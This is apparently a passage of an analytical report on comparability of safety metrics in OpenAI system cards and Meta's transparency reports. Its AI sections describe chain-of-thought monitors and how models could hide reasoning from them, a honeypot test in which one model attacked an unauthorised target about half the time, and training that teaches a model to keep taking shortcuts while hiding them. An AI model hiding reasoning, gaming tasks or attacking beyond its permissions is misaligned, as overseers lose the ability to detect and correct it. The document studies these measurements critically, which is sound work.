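Sometimes a company changes how it reports a score but publishes enough detail for outsiders to compare the old and new results themselves. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. Longer answers tend to meet more of the criteria, whether or not the extra text is useful. In March 2026 OpenAI reported raw scores along with the average length of the answers. By September it was reporting scores adjusted for length, and it published the formula, which subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

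The table's adjusted scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from applying that formula to the March results. All the other figures are OpenAI's.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2,676 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,311 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

From GPT-5.4 to Astra, the raw score falls by 5.7 points, but the adjusted score rises by 3.5. The headline numbers on the two cards, 62.6 and 58.3, suggest a decline, but one is a raw score and the other is adjusted. Astra scores slightly lower than GPT-5.2 even after the adjustment.

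All this assumes that the grader and the conversations stayed the same between March and September. OpenAI also thinks that HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise, so the one-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Astra means very little. It recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, but published results from both "for completeness". This is the kind of overlap that was missing from the forbidden-content test discussed earlier.

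### Two tests that OpenAI dropped

A company may drop a test for reasons other than saturation. The GPT-5.4 card also covers monitorability, meaning how well a second model can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that the first model writes before it answers. On OpenAI's 13 tests, GPT-5.4 did slightly better overall than GPT-5.2 and somewhat worse than the older GPT-5. It did substantially worse than GPT-5 in two groups of tests, one called Memory and another whose decline OpenAI traced entirely to a test called Anti-Scheming. OpenAI said it would leave Memory and Anti-Scheming out of future cards until it had better versions.

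OpenAI attributed this to faulty grading, which it described in some detail. On Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for anything suspicious, but the grader counted only one kind of failure, so the monitor could flag something dubious and have it scored as a false alarm. On Memory, OpenAI planted a hint and checked whether the model used it. The model often used the hint openly in its reasoning and the monitor flagged it, but the grader judged that the final answer hadn't changed, so the flag also counted as a false alarm.

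That account is plausible, and OpenAI published the bad results before withdrawing the tests. But the same kind of grading produced GPT-5's better scores, so a grading fault explains the decline only if it affected GPT-5.4 more. That could happen if, for instance, GPT-5.4 more often mentions hints that don't affect its answer, but OpenAI could not fully rule out other explanations. The card also notes that GPT-5.4's reasoning on these two tests was much shorter than GPT-5's. Monitors generally do better with longer reasoning, so part of the decline may have been real.

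OpenAI measured a decline in monitorability on these tasks and had specific reasons to doubt the result, but those reasons don't show that monitorability held steady. The series no longer includes the tests that might have settled the question. People also tend to look hardest for faults in a test when they dislike its result, so OpenAI might have kept an equally faulty test that made the model look good.

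Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. That made it more important to know whether GPT-5.4's results were an early sign of the same problem or a grading error. OpenAI could still find out by running GPT-5.4 on the repaired tests.

Re-running older models can make a comparison possible even when the reporting format changes. In a related test, OpenAI measures how well a model can control its own written reasoning when told to. A model with this ability could hide things from a monitor, so lower scores are better. GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The Astra card instead gives figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, typically a few characters). Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the two cards' figures can't be compared directly. But the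 Astra card also includes older models tested at the same length as Astra. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase is far too large to be explained by the new format.

### Cards that change after publication

Even a single card's numbers can change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and its change log has six entries from the following 26 days. Some add new products or clarify the wording. In one, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

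The log doesn't give the old values. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 63.4 for Astra on HealthBench Professional, while the corrected card lists 64.7. The 63.4 is probably the uncorrected score, in which case the correction increased Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

On September 22 OpenAI also reran slightly updated versions of several alignment tests. One was the "honeypot" test, which gives a model extremely difficult hacking problems and plants an easier target nearby that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI's documents now contain three figures for how often each model went after that target.

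| Where the figure appears | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | 48.2% | 0% |
| System card, main text | 55.4% | 0% |
| System card, appendix with the updated test | 59.6% | 0% |

The updated test presumably explains the last difference. The announcement may use other settings or a narrower definition of an attack. The main finding still holds, because Astra never attacked the planted target and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about half the time. But Sol's figure varies by 11 points across the documents, so if a future model scored 50% on some version of this test, readers couldn't tell whether it had improved on Sol without knowing which version OpenAI used.

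OpenAI made similar changes to another test, which looks at whether models reason about how they will be graded. It rewrote the names and definitions in that section and, "to reduce confusion", removed a chart comparing results. The previous card used a different term for the closest measure, so a reader who searches both documents for the same term will miss the connection.

A change log is much better than silent editing, and OpenAI's is dated and fairly specific, but it would be more useful if it kept the replaced numbers. Until it does, anyone who quotes a card needs to record the date they read it.

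### A statistic published once

A related weakness of figures on real use is that a company may publish them only once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

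A single estimate cannot show a change, and for events this rare, even two might not be enough. Suppose 0.10% of users are in some kind of crisis. The company's classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, so the estimate is 0.13%. If the company then improves the classifier so that it wrongly flags only 0.02%, the next estimate is 0.10%, almost a quarter lower, even though the same share of users is in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones."

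Georgetown Law (2025) pointed out a week later that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified these conversations and had not committed to regular updates. OpenAI returned to the subject in a May 2026 post about helping ChatGPT recognise context in sensitive conversations, according to ConductAtlas, which logs changes to companies' web pages. But to establish a trend from the October figures, OpenAI would have to repeat the estimate with the same definitions and classifier, or also apply any new classifier to the old conversations.

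These percentages also describe the users more than the chatbot. They estimate p, not q, in the formula for the overall rate. OpenAI's evidence about the chatbot's conduct was that the October update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Without the rate before the update, a reader can't tell whether it fell from 50% to 10–17.5% or from 1% to 0.2–0.35%.

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, argued in a *New York Times* essay (republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*) that the company should report on mental-health risks at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter. He noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do this for other kinds of safety data.

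A schedule alone would not make the figures comparable. Meta changed the way it counted links in its widely viewed content report in 2022, and its reviewers began labelling nudity on Instagram differently in late 2025, both in the middle of a regular series. But a regular series makes such breaks visible. When the Instagram figure jumped, readers could compare it with the previous quarter's, and Meta had to explain the change. A company that publishes whenever it likes can leave out a figure that would need explaining.

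### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI had already tried to build something like a continuous record of its safety tests. Its evaluations hub, launched in May 2025, was supposed to share results "on an ongoing basis" and not only when a model launched. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also described the hub as a page that OpenAI should update regularly. OpenAI promised periodic updates but set no schedule.

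OpenAI changed the hub page after its launch. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a tutorial by xinli95, lists the standard, challenging and Production Benchmarks sets together on the hub, and OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks only in July 2025. If OpenAI ran the same models on all three sets, the hub has the results needed to link the old tests to the new ones, which the July card lacks.

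But the hub was poorly designed for finding drift. At launch, visitors chose a test and compared models by name, and a name such as GPT-4o could cover several versions in a year. Tracking change over time would require a row for each dated version, with old rows kept when new ones were added. The tests also covered only forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. None measured sycophancy, even though the hub opened about two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

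OpenAI's Deployment safety site doesn't fill this gap, because a reader who wants to trace one test's history there has to collect the results from each card and check for every change in the method.

### What a comparison needs

When a company introduces a new test, the best way to keep its reports comparable is to overlap the old and new tests. It can run several older, dated versions of its models on the new test, and keep publishing results from the old one until the new one has some history. It should do this while models still score differently on the old test.

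Language models now do much of the grading, and an update to the grader can change every score. The company can keep using the old grader, but then it also keeps that grader's mistakes. A better method is to save the old model's answers and mark them again with the new grader. If the old model's score falls from 90% to 87%, the change of grader caused the three-point drop.

Readers also need to know how much of a difference could be due to chance. The Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks. In severe biology cases, GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted 12.1% of attacks (8.8% to 15.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% (7.4% to 13.5%), which is no evidence of a difference. In severe violence cases, the figures were 38.0% (33.1% to 43.0%) and 48.3% (43.2% to 53.3%), so the newer model did better on this set.

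When a card gives the raw counts, outsiders can work out a rough interval. OpenAI replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted 42 flags for serious misbehaviour with the new model and 66 with the old one, which it summarises as 36% fewer. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval from about 6% fewer to 57% fewer, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

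These intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. OpenAI noted that the intervals for its 2025 tests of dangerous capabilities reflected how a model's answers vary when it attempts the same problems repeatedly, but not all of the variation between problems. They can therefore be too narrow when a test has few problems. Intervals of this sort also don't account for differences caused by a new grader or a rewritten test.

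To repeat a test, or at least notice when it has changed, an outsider needs the number of cases, the exact version and settings of the model, the grader's instructions and the scoring rule. Among OpenAI's tests, HealthBench comes closest to providing these, since its conversations are public and the company gives the length formula. The Production Benchmarks draw on users' conversations, so OpenAI has good privacy reasons not to release them in full. A company could still publish the number of cases and a version label that changes whenever the set of cases does.

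McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard, STREAM, to help outsiders judge whether a model report describes its tests in enough detail. It includes a three-page template and initially covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It addresses only how a company describes its tests, so a company could follow it in full and still replace a test before its next report.

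## What the published number counts

The third premise is that the company counts the behaviour readers care about. A company can describe the right system and measure it the same way every time, but still count something else. Facebook's widely viewed content report is a good test case because Meta defines its terms precisely and has logged only a few changes to them since 2021.

### What counts as a view

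Meta counts a view when a post or video covers at least half of the screen for at least a quarter of a second, so scrolling past a post without reading it can count as a view. A viewer is an account that has seen the post at least once, so someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer.

The report covers only the US Feed and leaves out advertisements, the carousel at the top, and other parts of the app such as Marketplace. Meta credits views of a reshared post to the original, so a hoax that a thousand people reshare counts as one item. If a thousand people each upload their own copy, Meta presumably counts a thousand separate items, each with fewer views.

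The top-20 lists rank items by number of viewers. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) pointed out that this measures reach but not repetition. A Page that 100 million people see once in three months ranks above a Page that 90 million people see every day.

Meta counts subdomains separately in its list of domains, so numbered servers belonging to GIPHY, a library of animated images, filled five of the 20 places in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

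### Views or engagement

Facebook launched the report during an argument about what was popular on its platform. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had been using CrowdTangle to publish lists of the posts with the most engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and other reactions. Right-wing commentators and Pages regularly topped these lists. Facebook's first list, ranked by viewers, was very different. WHYY's *Facebook reveals most viewed posts to rebut claims it’s rife with disinformation* describes a word-search meme that more than 80 million people saw and a post asking whether sugar goes in spaghetti.

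Facebook argued that people see far more posts than they react to. Anna Stepanov, then a director of product management there, said the content with the most engagement "isn't necessarily the content that people most see", and that the company wanted to represent people's actual experience. If the question is what appears on people's screens, she was right to prefer counting views, because a ranking by engagement leaves out everything people look at without reacting.

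Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) collects several critics' replies. Ethan Zuckerman, of the University of Massachusetts, thought most of the top posts looked like spam and said he would have told a student who handed in such a list to redo the analysis. Robyn Caplan, a researcher at Data & Society, saw the switch to measuring reach as an attempt to play down Facebook's influence on politics and public health. The company had also shelved an earlier version of the report, covering the first quarter of 2021.

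Alice Marwick, of the University of North Carolina, objected that the lists omitted private posts, so a link that five million people shared on private accounts would not appear. The 2026 editions state that the counts include private content. But Meta's guide to the report describes "private" content as content that was once public, so her objection may still hold.

Zuckerman's complaint is weaker than it sounds, because if spam reached the most people, a list with spam at the top is accurate and embarrassing for Facebook. The engagement lists were also useful, since a comment is better evidence that a post affected someone than the post appearing on a screen for a quarter of a second, although people also comment to object.

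Neither ranking could settle whether Facebook's software favoured divisive posts. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many views each kind of post received across all posts, not just the most popular. A change to the software that doubled the views of thousands of little-seen, angry posts could leave both rankings unchanged.

### What can happen outside the top 20

Facebook's lists of its most viewed content cover only a tiny share of what people see. In 2021 the company stressed that even this content made up less than 0.1% of all views, because each person's Feed is so personalised. It meant to reassure people that no single post dominates. According to Meta, the top 20 posts accounted for about 0.03% of views in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

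Harmful content could double from 0.05% of views to 0.10% without any of it entering the first-quarter list. The 20 posts on that list had about 575 million viewers between them, counting a person once for each post. If each viewer saw each post about once, the whole Feed had roughly 2 trillion views that quarter, so the doubling would add about a billion. A thousand posts with a million views each would be enough, and none would reach the 23.6 million viewers needed to make the list.

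The lists can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to harm. Only nine of the top 20 Pages in the first quarter of 2026 were still there in the second. The Page in first place, "Things You Don't Know", fell from 131.9 million viewers to below the 81.6 million needed for the second list. The new leader, conservative commentator David J. Harris Jr., had 139.4 million viewers after missing the first list. Outsiders can't tell from the lists whether he posted more, had a few unusually popular posts, or benefited from a change in how Facebook ranks content. The top 20 Pages together also received only about 1.6% of views.

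### Where posts come from

The report also has a table that covers every view in the Feed, sorted by where the post came from. This makes it much better evidence of change than the lists.

| Source of the post | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups the person joined | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Accounts the person follows publicly | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Recommendations from unconnected sources | 39.0% | 36.6% |
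| Other | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Recommendations are now the largest category by a wide margin. Yet the same editions still open their description of the Feed with the claim that posts without links from friends or groups are "by far" the most common. Such posts made up 33.0% of views in the first quarter, while recommended posts without links made up 38.8%. The claim looks like a leftover from an earlier edition, and it would mislead a reader who skipped the table.

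In the first edition, covering the second quarter of 2021, 57% of the posts people saw came from friends or family, according to WHYY. Five years later the figure for friends was 20.2%. A drop that large is strong evidence that the Feed changed, even allowing for some differences in definition. (The categories overlap, for example when a friend posts in a group, and Meta assigns each post to the first category that fits. Its log of changes mentions no alteration to that order.)

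The share of views going to posts without links rose from 87% to 98.9% over the same period. This figure depends more on what counts as a link. Since 2022, Meta has counted a link in its rankings only if it produced a preview. If the same rule applies to this breakdown, some posts counted as having no links may still contain them in their text.

Small movements are harder to interpret. Recommendations fell by 2.4 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, but "Other" rose by one point, as did posts from friends. Meta says "Other" includes "logging discrepancies" and less common products such as Events. If the extra point consisted of recommended posts that the system failed to label, the real fall was 1.4 points.

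The table also doesn't show what caused the change. Facebook might have recommended fewer posts, or friends might have posted more in the spring. People might also have started following accounts that Facebook used to recommend to them, which would move those posts to another row without changing what anyone saw. This could explain very little of the change, because the share from publicly followed accounts rose by only 0.1 points.

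Meta handled one change of definition very well. When it changed how it counted links, it published the lists of links and domains in its May 2022 report under both the old method and the new one. It dropped the old method in the next report, according to its log. Readers could therefore see how the new method changed the rankings before it replaced the old one. Meta's enforcement figures have since gone through larger changes without a similar side-by-side comparison.

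### Prevalence, removals and the proactive rate

Besides prevalence, Meta's enforcement reports contain two measures that are easy to misread. Removals (which Meta calls "content actioned") are the number of items the company acted against. The proactive rate is the share of those items that Meta found before anyone reported them.

The proactive rate leaves out everything that Meta missed. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts and Meta removes 50 of them, of which its own software found 48 first. The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%, even though Meta has removed only 5% of the hateful posts.

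Facebook's real figures in 2021 were similar. It reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech, but internal documents disclosed that autumn by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. Both numbers can be right, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook acted on and the second is a share of all hate speech. Facebook replied that focusing on removals was wrong, because it also showed suspect posts to fewer people, and that prevalence was the better measure. That is a reasonable argument for using prevalence, but it doesn't justify treating a high proactive rate as a sign of success.

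The proactive rate Meta reported for hate speech is the share of the posts it acted on that it had found before a user complained. The rate leaves out posts that Meta never found, and many people may have seen the others before Meta found them. People still misread it. In its coverage of an Australian inquiry in 2026, Law Society Journal paraphrased a witness as stating that Meta had for years reported catching over 90% of hate speech before anyone saw it.

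For fake accounts, the proactive rate has barely moved while the number of removals has changed a lot. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in written evidence that it had consistently found more than 99% of the fake accounts it removed before anyone reported them. The number it removed from Facebook fell from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million two quarters later, then rose to about 1.1 billion by the end of 2025. Fewer people may have created fake accounts in early 2025, or Meta may have caught fewer, and the proactive rate would have stayed above 99% in either case.

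### Hate speech after January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed its enforcement and its rules at the same time. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company kept searching for illegal and high-severity content but relied more on users' reports for less serious violations. It also turned off some automated systems and required more confidence before removing a post. The company rewrote its hate speech policy, now called "hateful conduct". The Social Science Research Council's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, an item from the Open Terms Archive, describes the new version as significantly broadening what is allowed.

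The effect on removals was large. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission* reports figures that the Australian inquiry heard in July 2026. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, removals of hate speech fell from about 5.8 million items to 1.2 million on Facebook, and from 7.4 million to 2 million on Instagram. The proactive rate also fell in a range of policy areas. Both measures correctly showed a change in how Meta enforced its rules, which is the kind of change they are suited to showing.

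In its latest enforcement report, covering the first half of 2026, Meta describes prevalence as generally stable, with nudity and violent content the only exceptions. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the inquiry that hateful conduct was roughly 0.02% of content, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026).

The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that this combination "should not be possible". Either Meta used to remove huge numbers of posts that nobody would have seen, or prevalence doesn't capture the hate speech people are shown. The institute's own figures suggest the first explanation, or something close to it, is quite plausible.

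The institute calculates that Australian Facebook users see about 577,000 pieces of hateful content per 100,000 users each year, or nearly six per person. (It puts the total for Facebook's 3 billion users at 5.8 billion views a year, but nearly six per person would be about 17 billion.) At the per-person rate, users worldwide would see about 4.3 billion pieces a quarter. After the change, Facebook removed 4.6 million fewer hateful posts per quarter. If each of those posts had received 100 extra views, total views of hateful content would have risen by about a tenth, and a prevalence of 0.02% would still have rounded to 0.02%. With 1,000 extra views each, prevalence would have doubled to 0.04%.

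So the dispute depends on how many views the posts would have received if Meta had left them up, and none of Meta's three measures gives that number. Some of the earlier removals were also mistakes, and leaving those posts up would not have added to prevalence.

The change in the rules is a more serious problem for anyone reading the trend, because prevalence counts violations of whatever rules apply at the time. *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry* (Maguire, 2026) reports that Meta's rules permit statements such as "immigrants are criminals" and "trans people don't exist". Views of permitted statements add nothing to the figure. If Meta stops prohibiting a kind of post, prevalence can therefore stay flat while people see more of what the old rules counted as hate speech. Meta could test this by having reviewers label the same sample under both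 sets of rules.

Prevalence also depends on whether reviewers recognise a violation. The inquiry heard of four antisemitic posts that Meta first judged acceptable and then removed after a second review. If the people who label the samples make similar mistakes, the published figure is too low.

A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, avoided the problem of changing rules by applying Meta's current rules to comments from before and after the change. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that the group collected nearly 8 million comments on US lawmakers' Facebook posts from the six months before and after the change, and used an AI system to find likely violations. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600. Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not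 increased during 2025.

The stable average and the fourfold rise could both be true, because comments under politicians' posts are a tiny part of Facebook and prevalence averages over everything people view. The study's figures are also counts, so some of the rise could come from a larger number of comments overall. Meta began promoting more political content in January 2025, which would tend to increase that number. Still, a stable average across the whole platform is very weak evidence against a fourfold rise in abuse under politicians' posts.

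The categories can also be too broad. Good told the inquiry that Meta doesn't track hateful conduct by the group it targets. According to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*, none of the major platforms could tell from its own data whether antisemitism on its services was rising or falling. Antisemitic posts could double without changing the combined figure if other hate speech fell by the same amount.

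### Violent content since 2024

Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook have changed much more. The table gives the figures and explanations from the company's successive summaries, including Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
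| Q2 2025 | Increased (no figure in the summary) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported prevalence roughly tripled over a year and a half. This isn't obvious from the summaries, because each one compares the latest figures with the previous period's and describes prevalence as consistent in most areas, with a few exceptions. Someone reading them one at a time would see several modest changes, each with its own explanation.

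Meta plausibly attributes the rise to more violent material, weaker enforcement and different labelling, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The largest increase came sometime between the first and third quarters of 2025, when Meta was both loosening its enforcement and retraining its reviewers. The table therefore doesn't establish that people see three times as much violence on Facebook as they did in 2024, but the rise can't all be put down to labelling either, because Meta itself attributes part of it to its efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake.

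Meta has repeatedly given relabelling as an explanation for increases. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in violent content to better training of the people who label samples. Reported nudity on Instagram rose in each quarter from the second to the fourth of 2025, and each time Meta attributed the increase wholly or largely to measurement. For the second quarter, it wrote that there had been "no actual increase in views". Meta may well have checked this, but its summary doesn't include the figure that the old method would have produced, so readers can't check it themselves.

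### Fewer mistakes

Meta instead emphasised that it made fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States after the January 2025 changes. It said it had halved them by the end of that March, and by the summer it reported a reduction of more than 75%.

These figures count mistakes, so they fall when Meta removes less, even if its judgement is no better. Social Media Today raised this objection at the time. Suppose a company removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and then cuts its removals by 79%, as Facebook did for hate speech, to 21. If it makes mistakes at the same rate as before, about three of those 21 removals are wrong, and it can truthfully report 79% fewer mistakes.

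Precision doesn't have this problem, because it is the share of removals that were correct, not a count. In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, excluding spam attacks. In the third quarter of 2025, when it first published global figures, it reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%. Because the 2024 estimate is so rough, these figures are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a halving of the error rate.

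About one in ten of Meta's removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake, but those mistakes made up less than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content people produced. Meta published both figures for that quarter, though the highlights of its next summary gave only the share of all content. The share of removals is more useful to someone whose post has just disappeared. Neither figure covers the harmful posts that Meta leaves up, and a company could get every removal right by removing only a handful of the most blatant ones.

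### When training changes what gets counted

A model's developers can also change what a measure detects. Suppose a company wants to know how often its model takes shortcuts, meaning it looks for ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. The easiest cases to count are those where the model mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning. But if the company penalises such reasoning during training, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking many of them.

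Suppose that on a fixed set of tasks the model takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 90 openly and 10 without mentioning them. After the penalty it takes 60, 30 openly and 30 without mentioning them. A company that counted only the open ones would report that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds.

The true fall would be 40%, and the hidden shortcuts, which are the hardest to catch, would have tripled.

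The penalty would also make the open count a worse guide to the total. There was one hidden shortcut for every nine open ones before the penalty, and one for every open one after it. Anyone still using the old ratio would estimate the total at about 33, when it was actually 60.

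## Whether test cases resemble real use

The fourth premise is that the cases a company tests resemble real use. OpenAI deliberately departs from this premise in its main safety tests. They use challenging prompts, picked because earlier models handled them badly, rather than representative prompts, which are sampled to resemble ordinary use. Challenging prompts keep a test from saturating, but they also tend to exaggerate how much a new model has improved.

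### Tests built from old failures

Suppose people use a chatbot in 10,000 equally common situations. The old model fails in 200 of them and the new model fails in a different 200, so users of either model get a bad answer 2% of the time. The company knows about the old model's failures because users complained or its own software flagged them, and it turns those 200 situations into a test. The old model scores 0% and the new one scores 100%, although the failure rate in real use hasn't changed.

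A test made from the new model's failures would favour the old model. But the company can't write that test before the release, because nobody has used the new model yet. By the time it can, the company is about to release a successor, and the test will favour that model instead.

Chance adds to the problem, since a chatbot can answer the same message well one time and badly the next. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a bad answer in every situation. If the company collects 200 of its bad answers and runs the same model on those situations again, about 196 of the new answers will be fine. The company can correct for this by using the old model's score from the second run as the baseline, but this doesn't address situations where the old model fails every time and the new one doesn't.

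Choosing test cases because earlier models failed on them puts only those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card, allows a rough check of how much this matters. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, and on a set meant to represent conversations with a lot of factual content. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on both sets, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's was roughly 30% lower on both. If selection had inflated the results, the gains should have been larger on the flagged conversations, so it seems to have made little difference here. One possible reason is that many of the flagged conversations came from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant.

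In other cases the bias is built into the test. The GPT-6 Astra card uses a fixed set of jailbreaks from two attackers that were both aiming at older models, and OpenAI called those models' low scores "expected". Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which is good evidence that Astra didn't just memorise them. The card's other jailbreak test is fairer to the older models because its attackers adjust to whichever model they are facing, and Astra improved on that test too.

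### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to help it respond to people in distress. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental-health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a new test of emotional reliance. OpenAI had built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic."

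A companion post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), helps show how far the tests and real use diverged, because it includes estimates of the change in real traffic and ratings by clinicians. In the table below, the first column of results is calculated from the test scores. For instance, the failure rate on the mental-health test fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%.

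| Topic | Fall in failures on the challenging test | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians (compared with GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | About 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |

Taken at face value, the mental health test implies that about 10% of the old failures remain, but OpenAI's estimate for real traffic is 35%. For emotional reliance, the test implies 5% and the traffic estimate is about 20%. Self-harm doesn't fit this pattern, but OpenAI had also rolled out extra safeguards, and its traffic estimate includes their effect.

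The traffic figures are also an imperfect standard. The mental health figure covers "challenging conversations" within real traffic, so it may not describe milder ones. The clinicians' column can't be compared directly with the other two, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5 and agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. They did also see an improvement.

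The jump in test scores is good evidence that the update fixed most of the failures OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI ran two dated versions of the model on the same cases, with more than 1,000 conversations in each test, so chance can't explain rises of 47 and 65 points. The scores can't show how often people got bad answers before or after the update, or whether the new version had started to fail in situations nobody had thought to include in the tests.

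The update made much less difference on the tests that already existed. The score for threatening harassment rose from 0.653 to 0.706, and the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Selection is not the only explanation for this contrast, because OpenAI designed the update for people in distress, so it should have helped most on the two new tests.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since checked how well challenging prompts predict behaviour in real use, and has compared them with a method based on representative prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

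1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model grade that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

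They applied it to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The sample covered only ordinary text chats by users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

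Predictions are more convincing when the people making them haven't seen the results. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved its method and registered its final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For earlier models, the team worked out retrospectively what the method would have predicted.

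### Which way the rates moved

At a minimum, a test should show whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Among categories whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for simulation.

These percentages come from only 13 comparisons, nine of them retrospective. Challenging prompts gave the right answer in seven and simulation in 12. A forum post by the team, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the percentages to "our GPT-5.4 study", but only four of the comparisons come from GPT-5.4.

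Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts were ties. Every model answered all the extremism prompts acceptably, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without extremism, challenging prompts got seven out of ten predictions right and simulation got nine. In the full set of 13 comparisons, simulation was right and challenging prompts wrong five times, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in 16. The comparisons involve only three releases, so they aren't fully independent. The results favour simulation, but the evidence for a difference is weaker than the gap between 54% and 92% suggests.

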